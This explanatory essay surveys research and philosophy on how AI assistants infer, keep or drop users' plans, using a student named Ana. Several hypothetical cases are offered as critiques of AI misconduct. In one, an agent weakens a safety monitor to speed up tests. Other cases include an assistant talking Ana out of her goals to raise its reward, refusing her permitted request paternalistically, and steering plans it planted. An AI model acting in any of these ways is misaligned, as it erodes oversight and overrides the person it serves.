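Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the game and compared CLIPS with several alternatives. One version of CLIPS used only the human's words, and another used only her actions. A literal assistant carried out the instruction as efficiently as possible, without considering her goal. They also tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and asked 100 people to judge 15 problems each.

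| Method | Probability given to the right gem | Share of the best keys and doors it chose | Length of the game compared with CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 1.00 |
| Words only | 55% | 83% | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 31% | 40% | 1.68 |
| Literal assistant | – | 54% | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 37% | Not measured |
| People | 67% | 85% | Not measured |

Some problems were designed to be ambiguous, so the right gem couldn't have a probability of 100% in every one. CLIPS's choices about how to help also closely matched people's average ratings, with a correlation of 0.96.

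The second test used 25 problems set in a simulated household. In one, the human puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to infer that she wants three of each. CLIPS gave the right goal a probability of 63% on average, compared with 37% for the version that used only words. With a literal assistant, the tasks took 48% longer.

GPT-4V did little better than the 25% expected from picking a gem at random. The model came out in late 2023, and it received only the last frame of each animation and no worked examples. Current models are far more capable, and this comparison doesn't show whether they would still need a separate planner to get these problems right.

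The tests of helpfulness also favored CLIPS, because the human in them was a program that followed a joint plan to its goal for as long as the robot seemed to be cooperating, which is very close to what CLIPS assumes. Real people might ask for the wrong key. CLIPS also has to check every goal on a short list, and it can't ask questions. The goals in its model never change, and each joint plan covers what both players should do, so CLIPS can't represent someone who has settled on a gem but hasn't thought about who will unlock the door.

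### Goals that emerge in conversation

Nobody can give an assistant a complete list of the things Ana might want. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* cites Bratman's idea of partial plans and describes a system called GOOD, which uses a language model to propose goals during a conversation. In the paper's running example, someone asks for cake ingredients, later says she wants a vanilla cake for 12, and then adds that it can't contain dairy. GOOD adds and removes goals as she gives these details, and keeps the list in plain English so people can read it.

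One version of GOOD ranks possible sets of goals by a tournament. The language model compares two sets at a time and picks the likelier one. The chosen set gets points for winning, and the other gets points for losing. A set with 6 points for wins and 2 for losses has an estimated win rate of 75%. The system acts on sets with a high enough win rate and can ask the user about the rest.

The paper tested this ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, the tournament found it every time, while asking a model directly for the best candidate or for probabilities worked 56% to 63% of the time. But when a model had to generate the candidates itself, the tournament was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. So the hard part seems to be thinking of the right goal, which an assistant normally doesn't have to do because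 it is given a list of goals.

In tests on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that kept only a record or summary of the conversation, at a slightly higher cost. Language models played the users and scored the results. Human evaluators ranked the methods in a similar order on a small sample. GOOD's very high interpretability scores are weaker evidence, because the scoring penalised any system that didn't display its goals.

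Conversations in these tests lasted at most 30 rounds, and if one became too long for the model, GOOD cleared its list of goals. Clearing the list may be harmless when someone is buying cake ingredients, but Ana's exam is months away, and she would expect an assistant to remember it.

### Asking about hidden goals

People often don't tell an assistant everything they want because they are wrong about what it will do. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from her current account and leaves her overdrawn.

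In November they reported tests of whether language models could detect such hidden goals in standard planning problems. Each model was given the plan the human expected the robot to follow, the human's mistaken picture of the starting state, the true starting state and some of the human's goals. It then had to name all of the human's goals. None of the models asked a question unprompted, but the instructions told them to name the goals immediately, which gave them little opportunity to ask.

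In a second experiment, the models first wrote questions, and another language model that knew the true goals answered them. The table shows how often two of the models then named every goal without adding any false ones:

| Type of problem | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making children's snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
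| Deliveries | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Questions helped a lot with blocks but hurt Qwen in most of the other problems. One reason is that the models started inferring goals that weren't there. Qwen added false goals to 11% of its answers without questions and to 36% with them. The simulated human was also unreliable. It sometimes listed every goal, which made inference unnecessary, and sometimes introduced mistakes. A real user would probably be less thorough but would know her own goals, such as what a rent payment was for.

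The models were fairly small, with 26 and 27 billion parameters, so larger ones may handle the answers better. Still, the results suggest that the advice to ask when in doubt is incomplete, because an assistant also has to use the answer without reading too much into it.

### Confidence and commitment

An assistant might be right about what Ana wants and still be wrong to act on it. If she has been reading about midwifery all week, the assistant could calculate a 95% probability that she is interested in midwifery training, even though she is only considering it. CLIPS and GOOD both calculate how likely a goal is, but neither estimates how settled the person is on it.

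This omission is common. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems for tasks such as writing, coding and design. They used Bratman's distinction to ask whether each design treats what a user communicates as a desire, which the system may weigh against other things or satisfy in part, or as an intention, which it is expected to carry out. The overwhelming majority didn't distinguish between the two and acted on whatever the user communicated. With so little to classify, the researchers could only describe what the two categories would look like.

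They propose that a system should offer a preview or a suggestion when the user is only weakly committed to a likely goal, and go ahead when she is strongly committed. Users could also mark part of a request as provisional. The assistant might show Ana the entry requirements for midwifery but wait for her to decide before applying. Its confidence that she is interested would be the same in both cases.

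Their review also distinguishes three reasons why a request may be incomplete. Suppose Ana asks for a study room without naming a day. If she has Thursday in mind and forgot to mention it, the assistant should find out. If any day would suit her, it can pick one. If she cares which day but hasn't decided, it may help to show her what is available, since she will form a preference by looking.

When a user picks a goal from options a system offers, the system has partly shaped that goal. Ram and colleagues found that few designs record who contributed what, and warn that people can come to believe a system's suggestion was their own idea. If an assistant suggested midwifery to Ana in March, it might then take her enthusiasm in May as independent evidence of what she wants.

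The review covers creative work, so it doesn't show how assistants that manage calendars or payments handle commitment. For most of the papers, only one of two researchers did the coding, using descriptions of the systems. But the finding is so lopsided that it is unlikely to depend on a few borderline judgements.

### Plans that people like and plans that work

The tests of CLIPS, GOOD and hidden goals used a program in place of a human user. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, studied real people, though the tasks were still small. In an interface they built called Planorama, 126 users answered maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. A trivia plan might tell the user to find out who the first tsar was and then look up where he was born.

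The study used 300 questions, each with two plans. Users first compared the plans and chose the one they thought would help them more. They then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to answer the question. Balepur and colleagues collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan. They combined accuracy and speed into one measure of helpfulness, using a statistical method from educational testing that accounts for differences in users' skill.

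The plan most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where chance would give 50%. Six reward models, of the kind developers use to train chatbots on human preferences, did about as badly, at 51% to 60%.

Noise may explain part of this. With about seven attempts per plan, the measure will sometimes rank the less helpful plan higher. If people chose the better plan 65% of the time and the measure identified it 75% of the time, the two would agree in just 57.5% of cases. But users were also generally no faster or more accurate when they happened to receive the plan they had preferred, and this comparison doesn't depend on ranking the plans. If people could tell which plan would suit them, they should have done better with the one they preferred.

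Users tended to prefer shorter plans, and in trivia they also liked plans that repeated words from the question. Many flaws became apparent only when someone tried the plan. For a question about which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, most users preferred a plan with a single search, but that search led one user to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly. Balepur and colleagues examined failed attempts at the least helpful plans and found that most of the steps were correct and that people had made mistakes carrying them out.

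Planorama's plans are instructions for reaching a goal the researchers set, so they aren't plans in Bratman's sense until a user adopts them. The study therefore doesn't test whether an assistant can understand a user's own plan, but it does bear on how an assistant should choose means to a user's goal. If Ana compares two revision timetables and picks the tidier one, her choice is good evidence that she prefers it but only weak evidence that it will better help her pass the exam. An assistant that knew her goal could also check, after a few weeks, how much anatomy she had learned.

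### Assistants in everyday use

Anthropic and OpenAI already instruct their models to look beyond the literal request. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. If Ana asks for a shorter covering letter, her underlying goal is to get a place on a course, and an unstated standard is that the letter must remain true. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the drawbacks of asking. It also restricts them to goals that follow from their instructions.

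These rules describe what the companies are aiming for and leave the hard judgements to the model. Neither the rules nor the experiments measure how well an assistant follows a real person's plan over weeks or months. To measure this, researchers would have to ask people like Ana at intervals what they had settled on, and compare their answers with what the assistant had assumed and done.

They would also have to check how the assistant did each task, because it could infer the right goal and still do harm. Suppose a software company tells an agent to speed up its nightly tests. The agent finds that a safety monitor is slowing them down, takes the instruction as permission to weaken the monitor, and speeds up the tests that way.

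This agent would have the right goal but would read the instruction much more broadly than the company intended. Someone who gives an agent a task usually leaves the means open, but her other plans rule some means out, and she rarely thinks to say so. The company was already committed to monitoring its agents. In Bratman's terms, that commitment should have filtered out any method that would weaken the monitoring, before the agent considered how useful the method was. An assistant that inferred only the goal of each instruction, however accurately, would miss this constraint because it came from a different plan.

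## Should a plan still be honoured when the person no longer wants to carry it out?

On Thursday evening Ana no longer feels like studying, and she asks her assistant to book the concert. Philosophers disagree about whether Ana herself has any reason to keep to a plan she doesn't feel like carrying out, and what the assistant should do depends partly on the answer.

### Does intending to do something give a reason to do it?

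If intending to do something gave a person a reason to do it, a ruler who intends to stay in power, and believes that this requires killing a rival, would have a reason to kill the rival just because he had set his mind on power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses this case to explain the bootstrapping objection, that a bad plan would help to justify itself. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* cites a 1981 article in which Bratman discussed the problem. Since Bratman doesn't count intentions as reasons, he needs another account of what is wrong with ignoring them.

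John Broome answers that rationality requires a combination of attitudes without requiring any single one of them. If Ana intends to take the exam and believes she can't take it without registering, she must intend to register, give up her intention to take the exam, or revise her belief. The ruler can meet the same requirement by giving up power, so it doesn't follow that he ought to kill anyone.

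Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, objects that even if Broome's view doesn't imply that the ruler ought to intend the murder, it still gives him a reason to. If he has a reason to avoid intending to stay in power without intending the murder, then he has some reason to intend the murder, because that is one way to avoid the combination. A stronger reason may still count against it. A defender of Broome could deny that a reason to avoid a combination is a reason for every way of avoiding it. For example, a reason not to drink and drive is hardly a reason to sell the car, even though selling it would prevent drinking and driving.

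Even if that reply succeeds, the requirement covers only what Ana intends and believes at any one moment. On Thursday evening she could drop her plan for the exam, go to the concert, and take the plan up again on Friday without ever being incoherent. Someone who thinks she should stay in needs a different argument.

### Reasons without plan norms

On Raz's view, the reason to carry out a plan comes from the value of its end. According to his facilitative principle, someone with an undefeated reason to do something also has a reason to follow one of the plans that would make it possible, whether or not she intends to do it. He imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and has never made feeding her two-year-old one of her ends. She still has a reason to buy food. Similarly, Ana's reasons to study come from whatever makes nursing worthwhile, so she keeps them even if she loses the desire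 to study.

Ana's decision in March can still matter because of what it led her to do. Raz says that if two films are equally good, buying a ticket for one gives someone a better reason to see it. She has given up a shift and read half the syllabus, which has a similar effect. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, lists this "snowball effect" among Bratman's own supports for stability. Acting on a plan brings a person closer to its goal and further from the goals of rival plans, and other people may come to rely on it. Raz can accept all of this without treating the intention as a reason.

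He also accepts that something has gone wrong with a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows she must make an offer, but never intends to make one. He regards this as a malfunction in how she responds to the reasons she sees, not as a failure to respond to an extra reason. He allows that some personal commitments and resolutions give reasons, so a serious vow might bind Ana where an ordinary plan wouldn't.

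*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes Raz's objections as special cases of Niko Kolodny's broader doubts about coherence. Kolodny argues that when we tell Ana that rationality requires her to register, we are only pointing out what she already thinks she has reason to do. The requirement seems to have its own authority because she believes she has that reason. If he is right, the mere fact that Ana planned to study gives her no reason to do so on Thursday night. She should ask how much the exam matters, how far behind she is and how good the band is.

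### Governing oneself over time

Bratman concedes that the general benefits of planning can't fully explain why someone should follow planning norms in a particular case. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) answers that these norms reflect what a planner needs to govern her own life, both at one time and over time. If Ana settled on the exam in March, dropped it in April and returned to it in May, her plans might be coherent on each day without her governing her life over the year. The result is what he calls "modest plan conservatism", under which Ana has some rational pressure to carry on, though good reasons for changing course can override it.

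The pressure to stick to a plan is weaker for its details than for the larger plan. Bratman notes that a sensible change to a lower-level plan can leave the links at a higher level intact. If Ana goes to the concert and studies for three free hours on Sunday instead, her plan to become a nurse still connects what she did in March to what she will do in June.

Kolodny objects that coherence valued for its own sake is a kind of "psychic tidiness". The appeal to self-governance improves on this by making coherence part of something people do care about. But it also makes the case for honouring any particular plan depend on how much a person cares about running her life as a whole, and at a given moment she may not care very much.

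### The toxin and the second beer

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a case in which it pays to intend something but not to do it. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scan will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by morning, and you can keep it even if you never drink the toxin.

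Suppose the money is worth 1,000 to you and a day's illness is worth minus 10. Intending to drink and then drinking gives you 990, while not intending to gives you nothing, so the intention looks worth having. But by the afternoon you either have the money or you don't, and drinking will only leave you 10 worse off. If you can foresee this, it is hard to understand how you could intend to drink at all.

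David Gauthier argued that a rational person could drink the poison, because the plan as a whole leaves her better off than she would have been without it. Bratman disagrees, because if having formed an intention could make it rational to swallow poison when drinking it brings no benefit, that would be a clear case of bootstrapping, in which an intention creates its own justification.

His case of temptation also involves someone who formed an intention for good reasons and now prefers not to carry it out. Bruxvoort (2023) quotes it in full in *Resolution and Resolve*. Ann likes to read after dinner but can't concentrate if she has had more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and a book to two beers and no book. After the first beer she briefly prefers a second, though she doesn't experience this as a compulsion. Many people think Ann should stick to one beer, even though few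 think anyone should drink the toxin.

Bratman explains the difference partly by later regret. If Ann has the second beer, she can expect to regret it when she wants to read later that evening. Someone who doesn't drink the toxin will be rich and healthy the next day and won't regret it. By this test, Ana should stay in if she expects to be sorry on Friday that she went out. If she expects to be glad, perhaps because the band is splitting up and she can catch up on Sunday, she can drop the plan.

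Kolodny could agree that Ann should refuse the second beer but reject this explanation of why. Ann would regret losing an evening with a good book, and that loss was a reason against the second beer all along. On this reading, her regret is evidence of the reasons she already had, and her plan adds nothing to them. The regret test also assumes that her later view is the better one, which is doubtful if something has changed her in the meantime.

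### Refusing to reopen the question

In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton describes a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let that intention be deflected. Someone who has resolved to study can resist temptation because the second intention keeps them from reconsidering. It doesn't give them a new reason to study, which would be bootstrapping.

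Holton thinks this can be rational because temptation often changes what people judge to be best, as well as what they want. He calls the change in judgement "judgement shift", and thinks it often happens because people sense that they are likely to give in. If, at six o'clock on Thursday, Ana begins to doubt that nursing is for her, the doubt may have more to do with the concert than with nursing.

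Alida Liberman objects that the second intention should be as vulnerable to temptation as the first. Whatever makes it seem a good idea to watch another episode of a series also makes it seem a good idea to reconsider the resolution to turn it off. She replaces the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, which a person can have because she wants to be someone who carries out her plans. Bruxvoort replies that temptation can overcome this desire too. Besides, following through on everything isn't a good way to be effective, since an athlete who never departs from her training plan, for example, is likely to injure herself.

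Bruxvoort thinks the most rational way to resist temptation is to cultivate a character that isn't tempted. That takes time, so it may help Ana next year but not this evening.

Holton and Bratman also face the charge of rule-worship, which J. J. C. Smart made against utilitarians who follow a generally useful rule even when they can see that breaking it would do more good. If Ana can see that going out tonight is better, the objection goes, it shouldn't matter that keeping a resolution usually turns out better.

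But in cases of temptation, we can't assume that she can see this. Suppose that on evenings like this one, when going out seems better to her, she turns out to be right one time in four. Going out leaves her 2 units better off when she is right and 2 worse off when she is wrong, so acting on how things seem leaves her 1 worse off on average. She would do better to ignore how things seem. She would then be relying on evidence about her own judgement, which isn't rule-worship, and Kolodny could accept it too. But the argument applies only where her past record is relevant. If the college moves the exam to September, her record on tempting evenings is no evidence about whether she still needs to study tonight.

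### Four ways to answer Ana

An assistant sees only a request for a ticket. Three quite different things could lie behind it:

- Ana is tempted. She still wants to be a nurse, the exam is five weeks away, and the concert sounds more fun than anatomy.
- She has learned something new. The college has moved the exam to September, and she has plenty of time.
- Her values have changed. Over the spring she has come to care less about nursing and more about music.

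The assistant could satisfy her present preference, or protect the plan by refusing to book. It could also remind her of the exam, or ask about it, and then do what she says. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend instead that it act by the standards of a good assistant.

They give some content to that standard. A good assistant doesn't presume to be certain of what someone wants. Faced with a hard choice, it respects her autonomy and helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It understands that her values can take priority over an immediate request, and it leaves those values free to change without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't discuss a case like Ana's, but their standard would probably lead to something like the bottom row:

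| Answer | She is tempted | She has learned something new | Her values have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the present preference | Books | Books | Books |
| Protect the plan | Refuses | Refuses, unless it knows the new date | Refuses, and holds her to a career she no longer wants |
| Remind or ask, then obey | Mentions the exam, then books if she still wants to go | Mentions the exam, hears about the new date, and books | Mentions the exam, hears that she has lost interest, and books |
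| Act as a good assistant | Mentions the exam and a free afternoon on Sunday, then books if she still wants to go | Books, and offers to spread her studying over the summer | Books, and helps her think about the exam at a better time without arguing for either side |

The first answer is right in two of the three cases, and it never insults her. It is weak in the first column, where it treats a passing mood as all she wants. Protecting the plan does badly in two columns and does real harm in the third.

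Reminding Ana and then obeying her works tolerably in all three cases, though it may mean asking her a question she doesn't need. The good assistant differs mainly in that it also looks for a way to keep the larger plan going, and it can skip the reminder when it already knows the answer. But the standard doesn't rank its parts. "Her values can take priority" and "respect her autonomy" conflict if Ana hears the reminder and says, "I know, book it anyway." In the table, her autonomy takes priority, but someone who gave more weight to her values might want the assistant to press her once more.

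An assistant also changes how stable a plan should be. When Ana had to rearrange her own shifts and lifts, moving her study evening wasn't worth the effort. Moving it may be worthwhile if the assistant can rearrange them for her. With good help, Ana has less reason to stick to the details of a plan, but she has as much reason as before to avoid choosing in the hour before a concert.

### When preferences change, and the assistant can change them

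*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case close to Ana's. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. The case for refusing is weaker with Ana, because she never asked the assistant to hold her to anything.

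They study such cases with a dynamic reward MDP, in which the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, written θ. This state can change over time, and the AI's actions can change it. A designer then has to decide whose evaluation counts at each step:

| Objective | Formula | Who judges each Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(step t; θₜ) | Ana as she is that evening |
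| Initial reward | Σ R(step t; θ₀) | Ana as she was in March |
| Final reward | Σ R(step t; θ_H) | Ana as she is at the end |

Adding θ, the record of Ana's commitment, to the state lets a reward function represent her plan, but it doesn't determine whether that commitment or her present wish to drop the plan should take priority.

Real-time reward resembles the first answer in the table above, and it is dangerous when an assistant plans ahead, because the assistant can raise the total by changing what the person wants. Suppose Ana gets 1 from each Thursday of study. The assistant could spend one Thursday talking her out of nursing. She would hate that, so it would count as −3, but she would then get 2 from a concert each Thursday afterwards. Over ten Thursdays, leaving her alone is worth 10 and talking her out of nursing is worth −3 + 9 × 2 = 15, so an assistant that maximised the total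 would talk her out of it. Over three Thursdays the totals are 3 and 1, so it would leave her alone. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive of this kind. A short horizon does not solve the problem either, because a system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later.

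Maximising initial reward resembles protecting the plan. It can lock people in. An assistant that maximised what Ana wanted in March would keep steering her towards nursing however much she had changed. It can also make her miserable by her later standards. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant serving his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

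Final reward has the same form as Bratman's test of later regret, and it shows the problem with giving that test to a machine. When Ana asks herself whether she will be sorry on Friday, she isn't planning to tamper with the answer. But an assistant rewarded for her having no regrets could earn that reward either by helping her pass or by convincing her that exams don't matter. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is similar to final reward, because people judge an answer after it may have persuaded them.

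They compare eight objectives, and each one either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective accepts an assistant's behaviour only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as having no assistant. Talking Ana out of nursing fails this test because the Ana of March would object. A brief reminder might pass if no version of her minded it. Doing nothing always passes, and it is often the only option that does.

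Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make this objection and conclude that designers should limit an assistant's influence on people's preferences without trying to eliminate it. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, longer-term commitments such as plans and identities, and values. Under their proposal, an assistant may pursue what seems good for the person within five limits. It should not increase conflict between the layers, bring about outcomes she would reject on later reflection, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. It should also keep its influence on her preferences small and gradual, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

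These limits compensate for each other's weaknesses. An assistant could satisfy the limit about later reflection by changing what Ana thinks on reflection, which the limit on influence is meant to prevent. To apply the limit on influence, a designer compares Ana's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline. If she would go out on 30% of Thursdays without the assistant and goes out on 45% with it, the difference is 15 percentage points. The designer sets one ceiling on the difference at any one time and another on the running total. For a study assistant, the right baseline might be studying with a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline or the ceilings, and how much influence the limit allows depends almost entirely on them.

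Like Broome's requirement, the limit on conflict between layers does not specify which side of a conflict to give up. Ana's wish to hear the band conflicts with her plan, and she could remove the conflict by losing interest in either the band or the exam. Kanwal and Tran suggest revising lower layers to support higher ones, which would favour the exam. That is reasonable when she is tempted, but if her values have changed, she has to give up the plan.

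### Telling a lapse from a change of mind

All of this assumes the assistant can tell which case it is in. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, show how hard that can be even in a controlled study. They asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons were repeated across sessions. On average, people changed their answers to these 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Some people seemed to settle on a simpler way of deciding, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow legitimate changes and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, but they acknowledge that choices alone don't show how or why someone changed.

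The same ambiguity appears outside the laboratory. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 records of how users' interest in a category developed. Users kept returning to the category in 77% of the records, and their interest faded in 13%. Another 1% were short bursts of interest, such as one concert, which might reflect a passing need or the start of a lasting interest.

Suppose an assistant starts with a 10% probability that Ana has given up on nursing. If she has, she will want to go out on 70% of Thursdays, and if she hasn't, on 15%. If she asks for a ticket one Thursday, the probability rises to 34%. It reaches 71% after a second Thursday in a row and 92% after a third. Inferring from her requests whether she has given up would therefore take about three weeks, and if she was only lapsing, she would have lost three evenings of study.

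Asking Ana is quicker, but judgement shift makes her answer least reliable when the assistant most needs it. An hour before the concert, she may be tempted to go and sincerely say that she no longer wants to be a nurse. So the assistant should book the ticket if she wants it, leave her exam registration alone, and bring up nursing over the weekend. This keeps her options open, as Kanwal and Tran recommend, and does her no harm if she really has changed her mind.

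She may also have changed her mind weeks before she mentions it. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests AI assistants on this delay by simulating months of conversation. It records the life event behind every change of preference, and separates the time of the change from the time the user expresses it. With this record, which real conversations lack, researchers can check whether an assistant is relying on a preference that the user has dropped. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) adds that most methods for training and evaluating language models still don't model changing preferences.

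### Paternalism, planted plans and harm to others

Refusing to book the ticket would be paternalistic, because it would override Ana's decision about her own evening for her own good. The refusal is mostly a nuisance if she can buy a ticket elsewhere in two minutes, but it becomes serious if the assistant controls her calendar and her money. Alice's case is different because she told the assistant to refuse her fast food. But people can normally release themselves from their own resolutions, and a rule that Alice could never cancel would bind her for life to a decision she made during one bad week in March. A fairer compromise is a waiting period, which Alice could set when she makes the request. The assistant would then accept a cancellation a day after she asked for it.

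The plan may also have come from the assistant. Suppose the assistant suggested midwifery in March, Ana agreed, and it now reminds her of the plan whenever she hesitates. By now she has turned down other courses, so the snowball effect gives her real reasons to continue, but those reasons arose from the assistant's suggestion. Self-governance offers her little protection, because she may be satisfied with a plan that began as someone else's idea. An assistant should at least give less weight to plans it proposed, and say that it proposed them when it brings them up.

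Some plans don't deserve a reminder. Suppose Ana is furious with a colleague on Monday and plans to report him for a mistake he didn't make, but by Thursday she can't be bothered. An assistant that protected plans would urge her to go ahead, and even one that only gave reminders would do harm by mentioning it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant might dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger, and might refuse to harm others directly. In Ana's case, it should let the plan lapse. An assistant therefore has to consider what a plan is for, as well as its structure, when deciding whether to support it.

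### What depends on who is right about plan norms

If Kolodny is right, protecting Ana's plan for its own sake makes no sense, because the plan has no authority of its own. That doesn't mean the assistant should satisfy whatever she wants at the moment. She still has her reasons for taking the exam when she would rather hear a band, and her present desire may fail to reflect them, just as her past decision might have.

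Kolodny's view still allows reminders, but it affects what they should mention. "The exam is in five weeks and you have four chapters left" gives Ana reasons to study, but "You said you would study on Thursdays" doesn't, unless it points to something else, such as a friend who is coming over to study with her or her habit of making bad decisions before concerts. On Bratman's view, the second reminder carries some weight by itself, because going out would interrupt something she has kept up since March, and she may care about that.

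Even Bratman's view doesn't support refusing to book. He appeals to the value of Ana governing her own life, and an assistant that enforced her plan against her will would be governing it for her. Refusal needs further justification, such as a request like Alice's. Given that request, Bratman's view can explain why the earlier decision matters in itself. Kolodny would have to justify the refusal by its results, or by evidence that Alice judges worse when she is hungry.

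The good assistant's standard is to do what helps Ana and respects her. It applies on either view, because people can agree on much of what that involves without settling what plans are worth. The views differ when her other reasons don't favour either option. Suppose Ana has chosen midwifery over mental health nursing, though she found neither better than the other. She hasn't applied or told anyone, and one morning she feels like switching. Chang would say that if she truly committed to midwifery, she gave herself a reason to stay. On Kolodny's view, she loses nothing by switching, and the assistant should change the form without comment. On Bratman's modest conservatism, she has a slight reason to stay, which is enough for the assistant to ask whether anything has changed since she decided.
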